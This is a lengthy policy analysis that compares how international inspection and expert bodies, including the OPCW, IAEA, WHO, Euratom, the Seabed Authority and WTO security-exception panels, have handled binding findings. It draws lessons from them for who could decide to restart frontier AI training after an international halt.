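During the civil war in Syria, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, sent a fact-finding mission to establish whether chemical attacks had taken place, but not who was responsible. In 2015 the Security Council created a joint team with the OPCW to identify the perpetrators. After the team blamed the Syrian government for several attacks, including one with the nerve agent sarin at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, Russia vetoed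 the renewal of the team's mandate, which ended that November.

Britain and other governments then took the question to a special conference of the convention's members, where no state has a veto. In June 2018 the conference voted by 82 to 24 to have the OPCW's Secretariat identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The decision needed two thirds of the votes cast and got 77 percent. Russia, Syria, Iran and China voted against. Russia argued that the convention gave the Secretariat no such power and that only the Security Council could assign blame. Supporters replied that a ban on chemical weapons means little if nobody can say who has broken it.

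The conference gave the Secretariat the power to name a perpetrator. Such a finding comes close to a verdict, but the Secretariat can't punish a state or prosecute an individual. In April 2020 its investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had carried out three attacks at Ltamenah in March 2017. The Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities involved. When Syria failed to do so, the states in the conference voted 87 to 15 in April 2021 to suspend its voting rights and its right to hold office in the organization. The Security Council imposed no additional penalty.

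States that wanted to use force didn't wait for the investigators. After an attack on the town of Douma on 7 April 2018, the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian targets within a week, before inspectors had reached the site. The OPCW's investigators attributed the attack to the Syrian air force in January 2023, almost five years later.

Sovereignty costs explain fairly well who objected in 2018. Syria stood to be blamed and Russia was its military ally, while most of the states in favour had no chemical weapons and little reason to expect an investigation. Sovereignty costs explain less well why the objectors couldn't block the decision. They had given up the ability to do so on their own when they joined a convention whose members can decide by a two-thirds majority. This pooling of authority allowed other states to delegate more than the objectors wanted.

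The objectors still stayed in the convention. They may have done so because the practical consequences were tolerable, since Syria lost only its privileges in one organization, and because leaving would have looked like an admission of guilt. Their staying is evidence that states will tolerate unwelcome findings, but weaker evidence that they would obey an unwelcome order. States that designed an AI halt with two-thirds voting would have to expect that members without frontier developers could likewise vote later to give the experts new tasks over the objections of members with such developers.

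### Inspectors and the decision to invade Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles. The main sanctions would remain until the Council agreed that Iraq had complied, so a permanent member could keep them in place with its veto, however favourable the inspectors' reports were. Resolution 2231 later avoided this problem for Iran by tying sanctions relief directly to the inspectors' report.

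By late 2002 the United States was threatening to invade Iraq. On 8 November the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441, which gave Iraq a final opportunity to disarm and sent inspectors back. False declarations together with a failure to cooperate would count as a further material breach, and the inspectors had to report any obstruction to the Council. The Council warned of "serious consequences" but did not state whether it would have to vote again before anybody used force, and governments disagreed about this from the beginning.

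The UN inspectors under Hans Blix carried out more than 700 inspections in Iraq in under four months. They found missiles that exceeded the permitted range and had Iraq start destroying them. They found no stocks of chemical or biological weapons, but reported that Iraq had not accounted for some of its old material. Mohamed ElBaradei, who led the IAEA, told the Security Council on 7 March 2003 that his inspectors had found "no evidence or plausible indication" of a revived nuclear weapons programme. Blix estimated that the remaining work would take months.

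France, Russia and Germany used these reports to argue that the inspections were working and should continue. The United States and Britain used them to argue that the gaps in Iraq's account proved it was still hiding weapons, and they trusted their own intelligence more than the lack of discoveries. More inspections might have narrowed the disagreement over facts, but governments also disagreed about how much doubt would justify a war.

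The United States, Britain and Spain abandoned a draft resolution authorizing force on 17 March 2003, when they lacked the votes and France had threatened a veto. The invasion of Iraq began three days later. American investigators concluded in 2004 that Iraq had no stockpiles of the banned weapons, so the inspectors' assessment had been more accurate than that of the governments that overrode them.

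Giving the inspectors final authority might have made the invasion harder to defend in law, but they would have had no means of stopping it. The veto didn't stop it either, because a state denied the Council's approval to use force could still go ahead without it.

States decide on the punishment in all of these arrangements, but the number of governments needed to block a step ranges from one in the Security Council to 31 for a chemical weapons inspection.

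| Arrangement and case | Who finds | Who decides | Who can block | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 (proposed) | Atomic Development Authority | The treaty fixes penalties and the Security Council applies them | No single state, once the treaty is in force | The Soviet Union abstained and the Security Council never adopted the plan |
| IAEA: Iran, 2025–26 | Inspectors report and the Board finds non-compliance | Security Council | A majority on the Board, any permanent member in the Council, and Iran by refusing access | Referral after 15 months, with new sanctions unlikely |
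| Test ban: North Korea, 2006 | Data centre analyses and states judge | Security Council | Any permanent member | Sanctions within five days |
| Test ban: on-site inspection | Inspectors | Executive Council | 22 of 51 members, by opposing or abstaining | Never used, because the treaty is not in force |
| Chemical weapons: challenge inspection | Inspectors | A member requests it and it proceeds by default | 31 of 41 members, within 12 hours | No request in the first quarter of a century |
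| Chemical weapons: Syria, from 2018 | OPCW Secretariat names the perpetrator | Conference of member states | More than a third of the votes cast | Syria lost its voting rights in 2021 |
| Iraq, 2002–03 | UN and IAEA inspectors | Security Council on paper, the invading states in practice | Any permanent member could block approval, but nobody blocked the war | Invasion without a second resolution |

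## Expert bodies whose decisions take effect, and where their power stops

Some international bodies outside arms control hold powers that governments denied to nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors. A commission of experts can clear the way for seabed mining even if most governments on the council above it object, and the European Commission can put a nuclear company under outside management. These bodies seem to contradict the claim that sovereignty costs keep binding decisions in national hands, but whether they do depends on what they decide about and what happens to a state that ignores them.

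### A voting rule that favours seabed mining

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea created the International Seabed Authority to manage minerals on the ocean floor beyond national waters. The United States and other industrialized states objected to the original terms, so governments rewrote them. The Centre for International Law's *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1994) gives the revised text.

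Anyone who wants to explore or mine must submit a plan of work, which goes first to the Authority's Legal and Technical Commission. The Authority's Council, which has 36 member states, elects the commission's members for their expertise. The commission decides by simple majority whether to recommend a plan. If it recommends one, the Council must approve it unless two thirds of the members voting reject it, including a majority in each of four chambers. Three chambers have four seats each, one for major consumers of the minerals, one for major investors in seabed mining and one for major exporters from mines on land. The fourth contains the Council's other developing states. If the Council does not decide within a set period, normally 60 days, the recommended plan counts as approved.

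If all 36 members vote, the commission's recommendation can reduce the number of supporters a plan needs from 24 to two. Rejecting a recommended plan takes at least 24 votes, including three in each of the small chambers, so two investor states could save a plan that the other 34 members opposed. A plan the commission hasn't recommended needs 24 votes for approval, and a majority against it in any one chamber is enough to stop it.

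This is the closest existing model for a default rule that permits an activity, such as restarting AI training. But the default applies only when the experts recommend approval. States can overrule a negative opinion by the ordinary voting rule, so the experts can open an area to mining more easily than they can keep it closed.

The Council has used the procedure for exploration but not yet for commercial mining. In July 2011, it approved an exploration plan from Nauru Ocean Resources, a company sponsored by the Pacific island state of Nauru, after the commission had recommended it. Alberts and Alegría report in *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* that no company has applied for permission to mine and that 46 countries want to slow or stop the industry.

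The 1994 agreement contains a second default in favour of mining. If a state asks for mining rules on behalf of a prospective applicant, the Council has two years to adopt them. If it misses that deadline and an application is pending, it must still "consider and provisionally approve" the applicant's plan. Nauru made such a request in 2021, and the Council missed the 2023 deadline. Governments disagree about whether the wording leaves the Council free to refuse. Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal* reports that the Council delayed the rules again at its July 2026 meeting.

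The Authority has no power over states that never joined, including the United States. The 1994 agreement reserved a Council seat for the state that had the largest economy when the convention took effect, if that state wanted it. The seat was meant for the United States, but the Senate has never consented to the convention.

On 24 April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining, including in international waters. A 1980 US law lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) license US companies to explore and mine there. A NOAA spokeswoman told Alberts and Alegría that the United States considers seabed mining a freedom of the high seas. In the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a metal-rich part of the Pacific, companies have sought or received American rights to an area about half as large as the one the Authority has designated for mining. Some of these claims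 overlap areas that the Authority has already contracted to others or reserved for future mining and for the benefit of developing countries.

American licences outside the Authority go back decades. Lockheed Martin holds two exploration licences from 1984, according to NOAA's *Deep Seabed Hard Minerals Mining*, which listed no commercial mining permits as of July 2026. The first certification of an exploration application under Trump, for The Metals Company, led to a lawsuit in September over public access to the documents (Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026)). The company expects a decision on its exploration licence and mining permit by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

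The seabed rule gives experts a lot of authority, but over a place that no state controlled and an industry that did not yet exist. Bradley and Kelley would expect low sovereignty costs on both counts. Now that companies want to start mining, the United States, the most powerful state outside the Authority, is considering their applications under its own law. The experts' authority is probably not the reason, because the voting rule favours mining and the United States seems mainly to want mining sooner. American opponents of the convention have also objected to sharing revenue from the seabed, which has little to do with who judges a mining plan.

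### Health emergencies that no government can veto

The Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO) can declare a public health emergency of international concern even if the country with the outbreak disagrees. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) sets out the current procedure. The Director-General first consults the affected state. If they can't agree within 48 hours, an Emergency Committee of outside experts gives its views, and the Director-General then makes the final decision. The state may argue its case before the committee but may not ask for a postponement. It may also propose declaring the emergency over, but the Director-General decides that too.

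The Director-General already had this power under WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005), and Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus used it in July 2022 for mpox, a viral disease that had spread to dozens of countries. Nine members of his committee had opposed a declaration and six had favoured one. The episode shows that the experts only advise and a single official can overrule them. It is weaker evidence of his power over governments, because the declaration singled out no country.

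In May 2026 Tedros declared an emergency over Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda before convening a committee, as dpa-AFX's *Ebola Outbreak In Central Africa Declared International Emergency* reports. The regulations provide for this sequence when the affected states agree that there is an emergency, because the committee then advises mainly on what to recommend.

Governments don't have to follow the recommendations that come with a declaration. The regulations define them as "non-binding advice", and they lapse after three months unless the Director-General extends them. A state may also take stricter measures, but if these seriously disrupt international traffic, it has to explain its reasons, and WHO can ask it to reconsider. Arbitration is compulsory only for states that have agreed to it. The regulations also exclude law enforcement and security measures from their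 definition of a health measure, so a government that closes a border for security reasons can argue that the regulations don't apply.

WHO declared an emergency over Covid-19 on 30 January 2020 and recommended no restrictions on travel. The next day the United States announced it would bar most foreigners who had recently been in China. Business Today's *Why WHO has declared the Ebola outbreak in DR Congo and Uganda* (2026) reports that WHO again advised against closing borders during the Ebola outbreak of 2026. Again, WHO could not stop a government that disagreed.

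The declaration is therefore closer to a finding than to a decision. It can still be costly for the affected country, because tourists may stay away and other governments may restrict trade with it even when WHO advises them not to.

Governments wrote an even more explicit limit into the Pandemic Agreement, which WHO's members adopted in May 2025. Under one clause, nothing in the agreement gives WHO's staff authority to change national laws or to impose measures such as lockdowns, travel bans or vaccination mandates. The agreement isn't in force yet. Governments can't sign it until they settle an annex on sharing samples of dangerous pathogens and the benefits from them, and in July 2026 they agreed they needed more time (WHO (2026)).

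The United States rejected amendments to the International Health Regulations even though they left WHO's recommendations non-binding. It had supported the amendments in 2024, as *The United States Endorses Amendments to the International Health Regulations* describes, but a new government rejected them on 18 July 2025, one day before the deadline after which silence would count as consent. The new government claimed that the amended regulations would let WHO order lockdowns, but the text still calls the recommendations non-binding advice. The new committee that oversees implementation is "facilitative and consultative in nature only".

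One American government accepted the amendments and the next rejected the same text, which is hard to explain if sovereignty costs are measured by legal effect. Officials may have feared that advice would later acquire legal consequences, as the Codex food standards did through the World Trade Organization. The amendments also added some duties, such as designating a national authority to coordinate implementation and developing the capacity to prevent and prepare for outbreaks. But the lockdown claim suggests that a government can reject a body over powers the body doesn't have.

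The United States was already leaving WHO altogether. It gave a year's notice in January 2025, but WHO had still not confirmed the withdrawal in May 2026, according to CNA's *Ebola and hantavirus outbreaks sign of our 'dangerous' times* (2026). WHO's constitution has no withdrawal clause, but when it joined, the United States reserved a right to leave. It owed about $260 million in dues.

### European control of nuclear material

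Six countries founded the European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, in 1957 to develop civil nuclear power together. Its treaty requires the European Commission, now the executive of the European Union, to check that companies and governments use nuclear material only as they have declared. The Commission employs specialist inspectors who can enter any site with such material, though it isn't itself a panel of scientists. If a site refuses entry, the Commission can seek an order from the president of the EU's Court of Justice, and in an emergency it can issue the order itself.

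Article 83 of the treaty lists four sanctions against a company that breaks the rules. The Commission can

- issue a warning
- withdraw benefits such as financial or technical help
- place the company under outside administration for up to four months, under a person or board that it chooses together with the national government
- take away some or all of the company's nuclear material

In August 1990 the Commission ordered outside administration for Advanced Nuclear Fuels, a German company whose plant had sent uranium to the United States without declaring it. The company sued, and the Court of Justice upheld the sanction in 1993. The Commission can also give orders to governments. In 2004 it directed Britain to deal with an old storage pond at Sellafield, where inspectors could not properly check the nuclear material. If a government ignores such a directive, the Commission can take that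 government directly to the Court.

The treaty makes the Community the legal owner of enriched uranium and plutonium under its safeguards, which recalls the Baruch Plan. But this ownership is largely formal, because the next article gives whoever lawfully possesses the material an unlimited right to use and consume it, as long as they follow the treaty's rules.

Euratom's control doesn't extend to defence. Article 84 exempts material meant for defence while it is undergoing special processing for that purpose, and afterwards if it is in a military establishment under an operational plan. France was considering nuclear weapons when it negotiated the treaty, and tested its first bomb in 1960. In 2005 the Court rejected the Commission's argument that Britain should have supplied data on the disposal of radioactive waste from a small naval research reactor it was dismantling in Greenwich. The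 Court went beyond Article 84 and ruled that the treaty doesn't apply to military uses of nuclear energy at all, even where the health risk to neighbours might be the same as at a civil reactor.

### Ozone limits that a majority can tighten

The 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals gives experts less authority than Euratom does, but it gives each government less control over its own obligations than most treaties do. Panels of scientists, engineers and economists assess the evidence at least every four years. Based on their assessments, the member states may adjust the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers.

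States must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can adopt an adjustment by two thirds of the votes cast, including a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. If 110 developing and 40 industrialized countries vote, an adjustment needs 100 votes, including at least 56 from developing countries and 21 from industrialized ones. It usually takes effect after six months and binds every member, including the up to 50 countries that voted against it. No member can opt out without leaving the treaty.

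Members have used this procedure to make large changes. In 1990 they agreed that industrialized countries would phase out chlorofluorocarbons, the best-known of these chemicals, by 2000. The panels then reported that the ozone layer was thinning faster than expected, and in 1992 the members brought the deadline forward from 2000 to 1996. They made both changes, and all adjustments since, by consensus. The possibility of a vote may have made holdouts more willing to compromise, but no government has had to obey an adjustment it formally voted against.

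The power to adjust applies only to chemicals already on the list. To add a new one, states have to amend the treaty, and an amendment binds only those that ratify it. They used this slower route in 2016 for hydrofluorocarbons, which warm the climate but do not deplete ozone. The original treaty also protected large economies by requiring the countries voting for an adjustment to account for at least half of the members' total consumption of the chemicals. The separate majorities replaced that condition in the 1990s.

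The experts' influence comes from the evidence and options they give governments. Their reports can make it embarrassing to keep using a chemical, especially once they show that an affordable substitute exists. But the experts cannot change a limit themselves, so the case is evidence that states will pool authority over a technical subject, not that they will delegate it.

### The case that fits worst

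All four arrangements have narrow mandates. They differ in how they treat defence and in how easily a government can escape them.

| Arrangement | What takes effect | How it treats defence | How a state can escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seabed Authority | A recommended plan, unless the Council rejects it | Covers only minerals, and states can keep disputes over military activities out of court | Leave the convention with a year's notice, or never join |
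| WHO | The declaration of an emergency | Excludes security measures from "health measures" | Ignore the recommendations, or reject amendments within ten months |
| Euratom | Sanctions on companies and directives to governments | Exempts military material | Leave through the EU's withdrawal procedure, as Britain did in 2020 |
| Montreal Protocol | A limit that states adopt by vote | Has no general exemption, but armed forces can use existing stocks | Leave with a year's notice, after an initial four years |

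The table suggests a trade-off between independence and legal effect. WHO's Director-General needs nobody's consent to declare an emergency, but governments can ignore his recommendations. Adjustments under the Montreal Protocol bind states, but states make those decisions themselves. The seabed commission has both independence and legal effect, but states had little to lose in this area when they gave it these powers. The theory of sovereignty costs predicts roughly this pattern, although four cases can't establish a general rule, and the same governments might have chosen similar designs simply because they were cheap to run.

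Euratom fits the theory worst. Nuclear material on national territory combines two of the subjects that Bradley and Kelley associate with the highest sovereignty costs, yet the Commission is independent and issues binding orders that a court enforces. The defence exemption doesn't fully explain why states accepted this, because France was the only one of the six founders that went on to build nuclear weapons. Some of the other five, unlike the Dominican Republic, could potentially have built them too. West Germany and Italy had advanced industries, and in 1957 and 1958 their defence ministers discussed joint work on nuclear weapons with France.

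The alternatives these states had to Euratom offer a better explanation. West Germany had promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its territory, and countries that bought American uranium would otherwise have had to accept American inspectors. Shared European control could look like a gain in freedom by comparison. The sanctions also fall mainly on companies, which makes this part of Euratom's work closer to what Alter calls other-binding delegation. These reasons are plausible but easier to find after the fact. A researcher ranking subjects by their expected sovereignty costs in 1956 would probably have predicted that states would refuse.

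Even so, Euratom's exemption for defence supports the theory better than a comparison between different organizations could. The same governments, in the same treaty, gave the Commission power to confiscate uranium from a civil plant but no power over uranium in a weapons programme. The material can be physically identical. Its legal status depends on the purpose a government has assigned to it, so a government with a weapons programme has considerable control over where the Commission's authority ends.

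## Who decides that something is a security matter

If states included a defence exemption like Euratom's in an AI halt, the experts' authority would depend on who could declare a training run, or the restart itself, a security matter. Political scientists disagree about what separates security questions from technical ones, and some treaties largely let each government decide for itself.

### Whether technical work can stay out of politics

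David Mitrany, a Romanian-born political theorist who worked in Britain, thought governments could cooperate widely if they kept politics out of the work. In *A Working Peace System* (1943) he proposed international agencies that would each do one practical job, such as running railways or controlling disease, with only the powers the job required. Governments would hand over small pieces of authority as needed, without having to settle who was sovereign. Mitrany hoped the benefits would gradually make borders matter less. Political scientists call this approach functionalism.

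The eradication of smallpox fits the first half of Mitrany's argument well, that technical cooperation can flourish between enemies. The Soviet Union proposed the campaign to the World Health Organization in 1958 and gave more than a billion doses of vaccine. An American, Donald Henderson, led the campaign's final decade, and the last natural case appeared in Somalia in 1977. The two superpowers were pointing nuclear missiles at each other throughout. But Soviet military scientists were also developing smallpox as a weapon, according to Ken Alibek, a senior official in that programme who moved to the United States in 1992. The cooperation didn't spread to security, as twenty years of joint work on the same virus gave the WHO no say over the weapons laboratories.

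Stanley Hoffmann, a political scientist at Harvard, offered an explanation for this kind of limit in 1966, in a reply to Mitrany's successors. They expected economic integration in Europe to spill over into politics, but Hoffmann thought it would stop at what he called high politics, which includes defence, diplomacy and a nation's standing in the world. In his view, a government can add up its gains and losses and accept a compromise in low politics, such as trade and welfare, but in high politics it would rather face dangers it controls than trust its fate to a common institution.

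The European Defence Community is a good test of Hoffmann's account. The same six countries that had pooled their coal and steel signed a treaty in 1952 to create a common army. The French parliament blocked it in August 1954, as the account would predict. The account explains less well why West Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg had all approved the treaty by then. West Germany had no army, so a shared one offered it a way to rearm. What a state could do without the agreement seems to have mattered at least as much as whether the subject was security.

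Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye argued in *Power and Interdependence* (1977) that issues have no fixed rank. They described complex interdependence, a situation in which societies deal with each other through many channels, governments rarely use force against each other, and military security doesn't automatically come first. Under these conditions, an issue rises or falls on the agenda as events and domestic pressure change.

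The United States restricted oil imports on national security grounds from 1959 until President Nixon ended the quotas in April 1973. That October, Arab producers cut their output and stopped selling to the United States, and by January the price had roughly quadrupled. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger then called the main importing countries to a conference, and they founded the International Energy Agency in November 1974.

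Hoffmann would have expected governments to keep tight control of an issue that had become so important. Instead, they agreed that if the agency's staff found that oil supplies had fallen by at least 7 percent, members would share oil unless governments voted not to. This made sharing the default on a question of national survival, or something close to it, although governments didn't activate the rule in the 1979 oil crisis. Keohane and Nye's account fits the case better, but they meant it mainly for countries that don't expect to fight each other, so it describes US relations with Canada better than US relations with China.

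### Security as a claim that others accept

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde took a different approach in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They asked how an issue comes to count as security, a process they called securitization:

1. Somebody with authority, usually a government, names something that must survive, such as the state or the nation.
2. The same actor presents an issue as an existential threat to it.
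3. The actor demands measures that ordinary rules wouldn't allow.
4. An audience whose support the actor needs accepts the claim.

If the audience doesn't accept an actor's claim that an issue is a security matter, the actor has only attempted to make it one. People can also stop believing that an issue requires exceptional treatment and return it to ordinary politics.

Almost any subject can go through these steps, including footwear. *Security Exception in WTO Law* (2019) describes how Sweden restricted imports of leather shoes, plastic shoes and rubber boots in 1975, telling its trading partners that its security policy required "a minimum domestic production capacity in vital industries" in case of war. Many of them doubted this, and Sweden dropped the quotas on leather and plastic shoes two years later.

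Securitization theory explains how footwear could become a security matter and why the claim didn't last, but it is less clear about which audience must accept such a claim. The Swedish government needed little from other countries to impose the quotas, so its claim worked at home for two years even though it failed abroad. In an AI halt, a government that called the restart a security matter might convince only its own parliament, but that could be enough to keep the decision under national control.

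A common objection is that threats exist whatever anybody says about them. An invading army kills people whether or not their government has called it a threat, and an AI system could be dangerous even if every ministry regarded it as a commercial product. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde could accept this. They were studying how the security label changes a decision, and they recognized that a security claim is easier to make when there are tanks on the border. This answer is reasonable, but it means their theory offers little help in judging whether a government is right to use the label. Experts who measure the danger may therefore still help an audience decide whether to believe a government's claim.

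### What Article XXI leaves to the state

Trade law gives governments an unusually clear right to make such claims. Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a 1947 treaty that is now part of the World Trade Organization's rules, contains a security exception. It lets a state take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" if the action relates to nuclear materials or to trade in arms and military supplies, or if the state takes it "in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

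The words "which it considers" make the clause self-judging, at least in part. Judges have much less to decide when a treaty permits measures a state "considers necessary" than when it permits "necessary" measures and leaves them to decide what was necessary. In a 1986 case, the International Court of Justice noted that a treaty between the United States and Nicaragua lacked the words "which it considers".

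For seventy years no panel had to rule on how much Article XXI, the security exception in the GATT trade agreement, leaves to the judgment of the state invoking it. Then, in 2016, Russia required Ukrainian road and rail freight bound for Kazakhstan or Kyrgyzstan to enter Russia through Belarus, and banned some goods altogether. Ukraine complained to the WTO, where panels of three people hear such disputes. Russia argued that Article XXI left everything to the state invoking it, so the panel could only record that Russia had invoked it. Russia didn't try to show that its restrictions obeyed the trade rules. The United States, which took part as an interested third party, also argued that the panel couldn't review the matter.

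The WTO panel in *Russia* (2019) disagreed. It accepted that "which it considers" could grammatically apply to the whole clause, including whether there was an emergency. But on that reading, the list of circumstances would limit nothing, since each state could declare that one of them existed, and a state's obligations under the treaty would depend on its own will.

The panel found support in the records of the American delegation that proposed the wording in July 1947. The War Department's representative wanted every country to interpret the exception for itself. Colleagues feared that other governments would abuse this, and one thought it would be better to give up on the charter they were negotiating than accept it. The delegation rejected the War Department's proposal. Later that month, an American delegate told the other countries that the exception mustn't be so broad that they could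 adopt commercial measures "under the guise of security".

The records are mixed, however. The American delegate also said that nobody could accuse a state of violating the charter if it acted under the exception, although a country harmed by the action could seek some kind of redress. This is close to the position the United States took decades later.

In the panel's interpretation, some questions belong to the panel and others to the state.

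| Question | Who answers it | Answer in Russia's case |
|---|---|---|
| Was there a war or other emergency in international relations? | The panel, from objective evidence | Yes, since 2014 |
| Did the state act during it? | The panel | Yes |
| What are the state's essential security interests? | The state, in good faith | Russia's vague account was just sufficient |
| Could the measures plausibly protect those interests? | The panel, which rejects only an implausible link | Yes |
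| Were the measures necessary? | The state | The panel didn't review this |

The WTO panel defined an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Ordinary political and economic disputes don't qualify. The further a situation is from war, the more precisely a government must explain which interests it is protecting, so that it can't relabel a trade interest as a security interest.

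Russia explained very little. It asked the panel to consider a "hypothetical" country whose neighbour had lost control of its border, saying it wanted to avoid disclosing secret information. The panel accepted this because the conflict with Ukraine was publicly known and the UN General Assembly had recognized it as an armed conflict. Russia therefore won the case, although the panel had rejected its argument about who could review its conduct.

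The panel also considered it irrelevant who had caused the emergency. Russia had annexed Crimea in 2014 and could still rely on the resulting crisis to restrict Ukrainian trade. If a treaty halting AI training used the same wording, a government that provoked a confrontation could cite it as a reason to resume training, unless the treaty excluded emergencies that a state had caused itself.

Governments that joined the case as third parties disagreed about how much a panel should review. *International Trade Law Through the Cases* (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025) reprints the panel's summary of their arguments. The European Union thought a panel should also ask whether a state could plausibly consider its measure necessary. China accepted that the panel could review Russia's claim but urged "extreme caution".

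The plausibility test is weak, but a state can fail it. In 2020 another panel considered Saudi Arabia's treatment of a Qatari broadcaster after the two countries broke off relations. The panel accepted that Saudi Arabia could prevent the company from hiring Saudi lawyers, as part of ending contact with Qatar. But it found no connection between the crisis and the Saudi authorities' failure to prosecute a pirate channel that was copying the company's broadcasts.

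### The steel tariffs

In 2018 the United States imposed additional tariffs of 25 percent on steel and 10 percent on aluminium. It used Section 232 of a 1962 trade law, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten to impair national security. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey each complained, and on 9 December 2022 WTO panels ruled against the United States in all four cases.

The Office of the United States Trade Representative argued in *United States*, a submission in China's case, that "which it considers" also let a state judge for itself whether there was an emergency. Towards the end of the proceedings, it added that there really was one, citing evidence that included statements by international meetings about global excess steel capacity. IELP Blog's *The Curious Case of US Self-Judging, Part 2* (2023) calls this "a curious thing", since a state that judges for itself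 shouldn't need to prove anything.

The panel in China's case did not find that this amounted to an emergency in international relations, and recommended that the United States bring the tariffs into line with the treaty (WTO, 2022). According to Kobayashi's *United States — Certain Measures on Steel and Aluminium Products*, a Japanese commentary on the ruling, the decisive point is that an emergency must be at least comparable in gravity to war. The panel never had to consider whether the tariffs were necessary, so the United States lost without an outsider judging how it protects itself. Later that month, in a dispute over origin labels, another panel decided that the United States had not shown an emergency in Hong Kong either (summarized in *United States–Origin Marking Requirement*).

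The United States rejected the steel rulings the same day. USTR (2022) said the country would not "cede decision-making over its essential security to WTO panels" and did not intend to remove the tariffs because of the disputes. The Biden administration was defending tariffs that the first Trump administration had introduced, so the refusal wasn't one president's policy. President Trump raised the steel and aluminum tariffs to 50 percent in June 2025.

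The United States could ignore the rulings at little legal risk. WTO members adopt a panel report unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it, which is an even stronger default rule than the one for chemical weapons inspections. But a losing state can appeal first, and the WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocks the appointment of its judges. US appeals therefore put the disputes on hold indefinitely, as *United States Notifies Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports on Section 232* explains. A default rule for restarting AI training would have the same weakness if it allowed appeals to a body whose appointments one government could block.

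The security label also had a legal effect, even though the defence failed. WTO rules let a country retaliate in some circumstances against safeguards, which are temporary restrictions to protect an industry from a surge of imports. China had treated the American tariffs as safeguards and retaliated. A panel decided in August 2023 that they were security measures, so China had no right to retaliate on that basis. The panel had accepted the United States' own description of the tariffs, and the United States was "pleased" with the report (USTR, 2023).

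The United States has since asked WTO members, in *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (March 2026), to adopt an authoritative interpretation of Article XXI that would change how panels read the exception. Under the text quoted in IELP Blog's *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026), a panel "would not review" a state's claim and would only "note the invocation" in its report. Russia had asked for much the same in the transit case. Adopting an interpretation formally requires three quarters of the members, or 125 of 166, and most members reject the American view, according to Akin Gump's *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception*. In late October 2026, Trade β Blog's *WTO REFORM* (2026) saw poor prospects for agreement in the reform talks as a whole.

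A government that wants complete discretion can get it more easily in a new treaty. The trade agreement that the United States, Mexico and Canada signed in 2018 keeps the words "it considers necessary" but drops the list of circumstances. A panel therefore doesn't have to determine whether an emergency existed, and it can review little except good faith. Negotiators of an AI halt would face the same choice. If the treaty let a state resume training when it considered this necessary for its security, an expert body's final authority would mean little. If the treaty also required a specific event, such as another member's proven breach, the experts could at least decide whether that event had happened.

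### How to recognize a security matter

Governments don't always announce that they regard something as security. Didier Bigo, a French political scientist, criticized securitization theory for paying too much attention to speeches. In his view, police forces, intelligence services and other professionals turn issues into security matters through routine work, such as building databases and sharing files. Routines leave traces, and researchers can look for at least four of them:

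- **Which ministry leads.** Kissinger's conference in 1974 showed that oil had become a matter for diplomats as well as energy officials.
- **Classification.** Under a 1946 American law, information about making atomic weapons was secret from the moment anybody produced it, even if that person didn't work for the government.
- **Exemption from civilian law.** The US Endangered Species Act normally stops federal projects that would wipe out a species. A special committee can grant exemptions, and it must grant one if the secretary of defense finds that national security requires it.
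- **Refusal of outside review.** The American response to the steel rulings is an example, as was Russia's claim that the panel lacked jurisdiction.

The two trade disputes look alike if we consider only the refusal of review, but they differ on the other signs.

| Sign | Russia's transit restrictions | American steel tariffs |
|---|---|---|
| Who led | The president, under a law that has him act on proposals from the Security Council of Russia | The Commerce Department investigated and the president decided |
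| Secrecy | Russia withheld information from the panel | The Commerce Department published its report |
| Exemption from ordinary rules | A sanctions law for threats to the country's interests and security | A trade law for imports that threaten national security, with exclusions for some products |
| Outside review | Refused | Refused |

James Mattis, the defense secretary in 2018, wrote that the armed forces needed only about 3 percent of American steel production. He agreed that unfairly traded imports could harm national security, but he worried about the effect of tariffs on allies. His letter suggests that the tariffs were at least partly ordinary trade protection. Even so, the United States kept refusing outside review after the administration that imposed the tariffs left office, which is some evidence that its objection to outside judges on security is genuine.

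Refusing review is the easiest of these signs to fake, because a government's lawyers can do it in one sentence. Moving an issue to the defence ministry or classifying research is harder, since it disrupts existing work and annoys the companies and scientists involved. But these signs can also mislead. For example, the US Army Corps of Engineers runs civilian dams, and officials sometimes classify a document only because it is embarrassing. Several signs together are more convincing than one, particularly if they appear before a dispute begins, when the government is not yet trying to win a case.

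## Whether restarting frontier AI training would be treated as security or technical

No government has yet had to end an international halt on AI training, so a forecast has to rest on how governments have handled similar decisions, and that record is mixed. The United States has tested and restricted advanced models mostly as a security matter, while the companies that build them have stopped and restarted their own training as an engineering matter. European law regulates commercial AI much as it does other risky products and excludes military AI.

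A government could also treat parts of a restart differently. It would probably let experts do much of the measuring, but decide for itself how much risk to accept and when to begin. It would almost certainly refuse to let outsiders rule on its military projects.

### Five parts of the decision

Ending a halt would involve at least five tasks:

- measurement: testing what AI systems can do and whether the safeguards on them work
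- verification: checking that no rival trained in secret during the halt
- acceptable risk: deciding how much danger is tolerable
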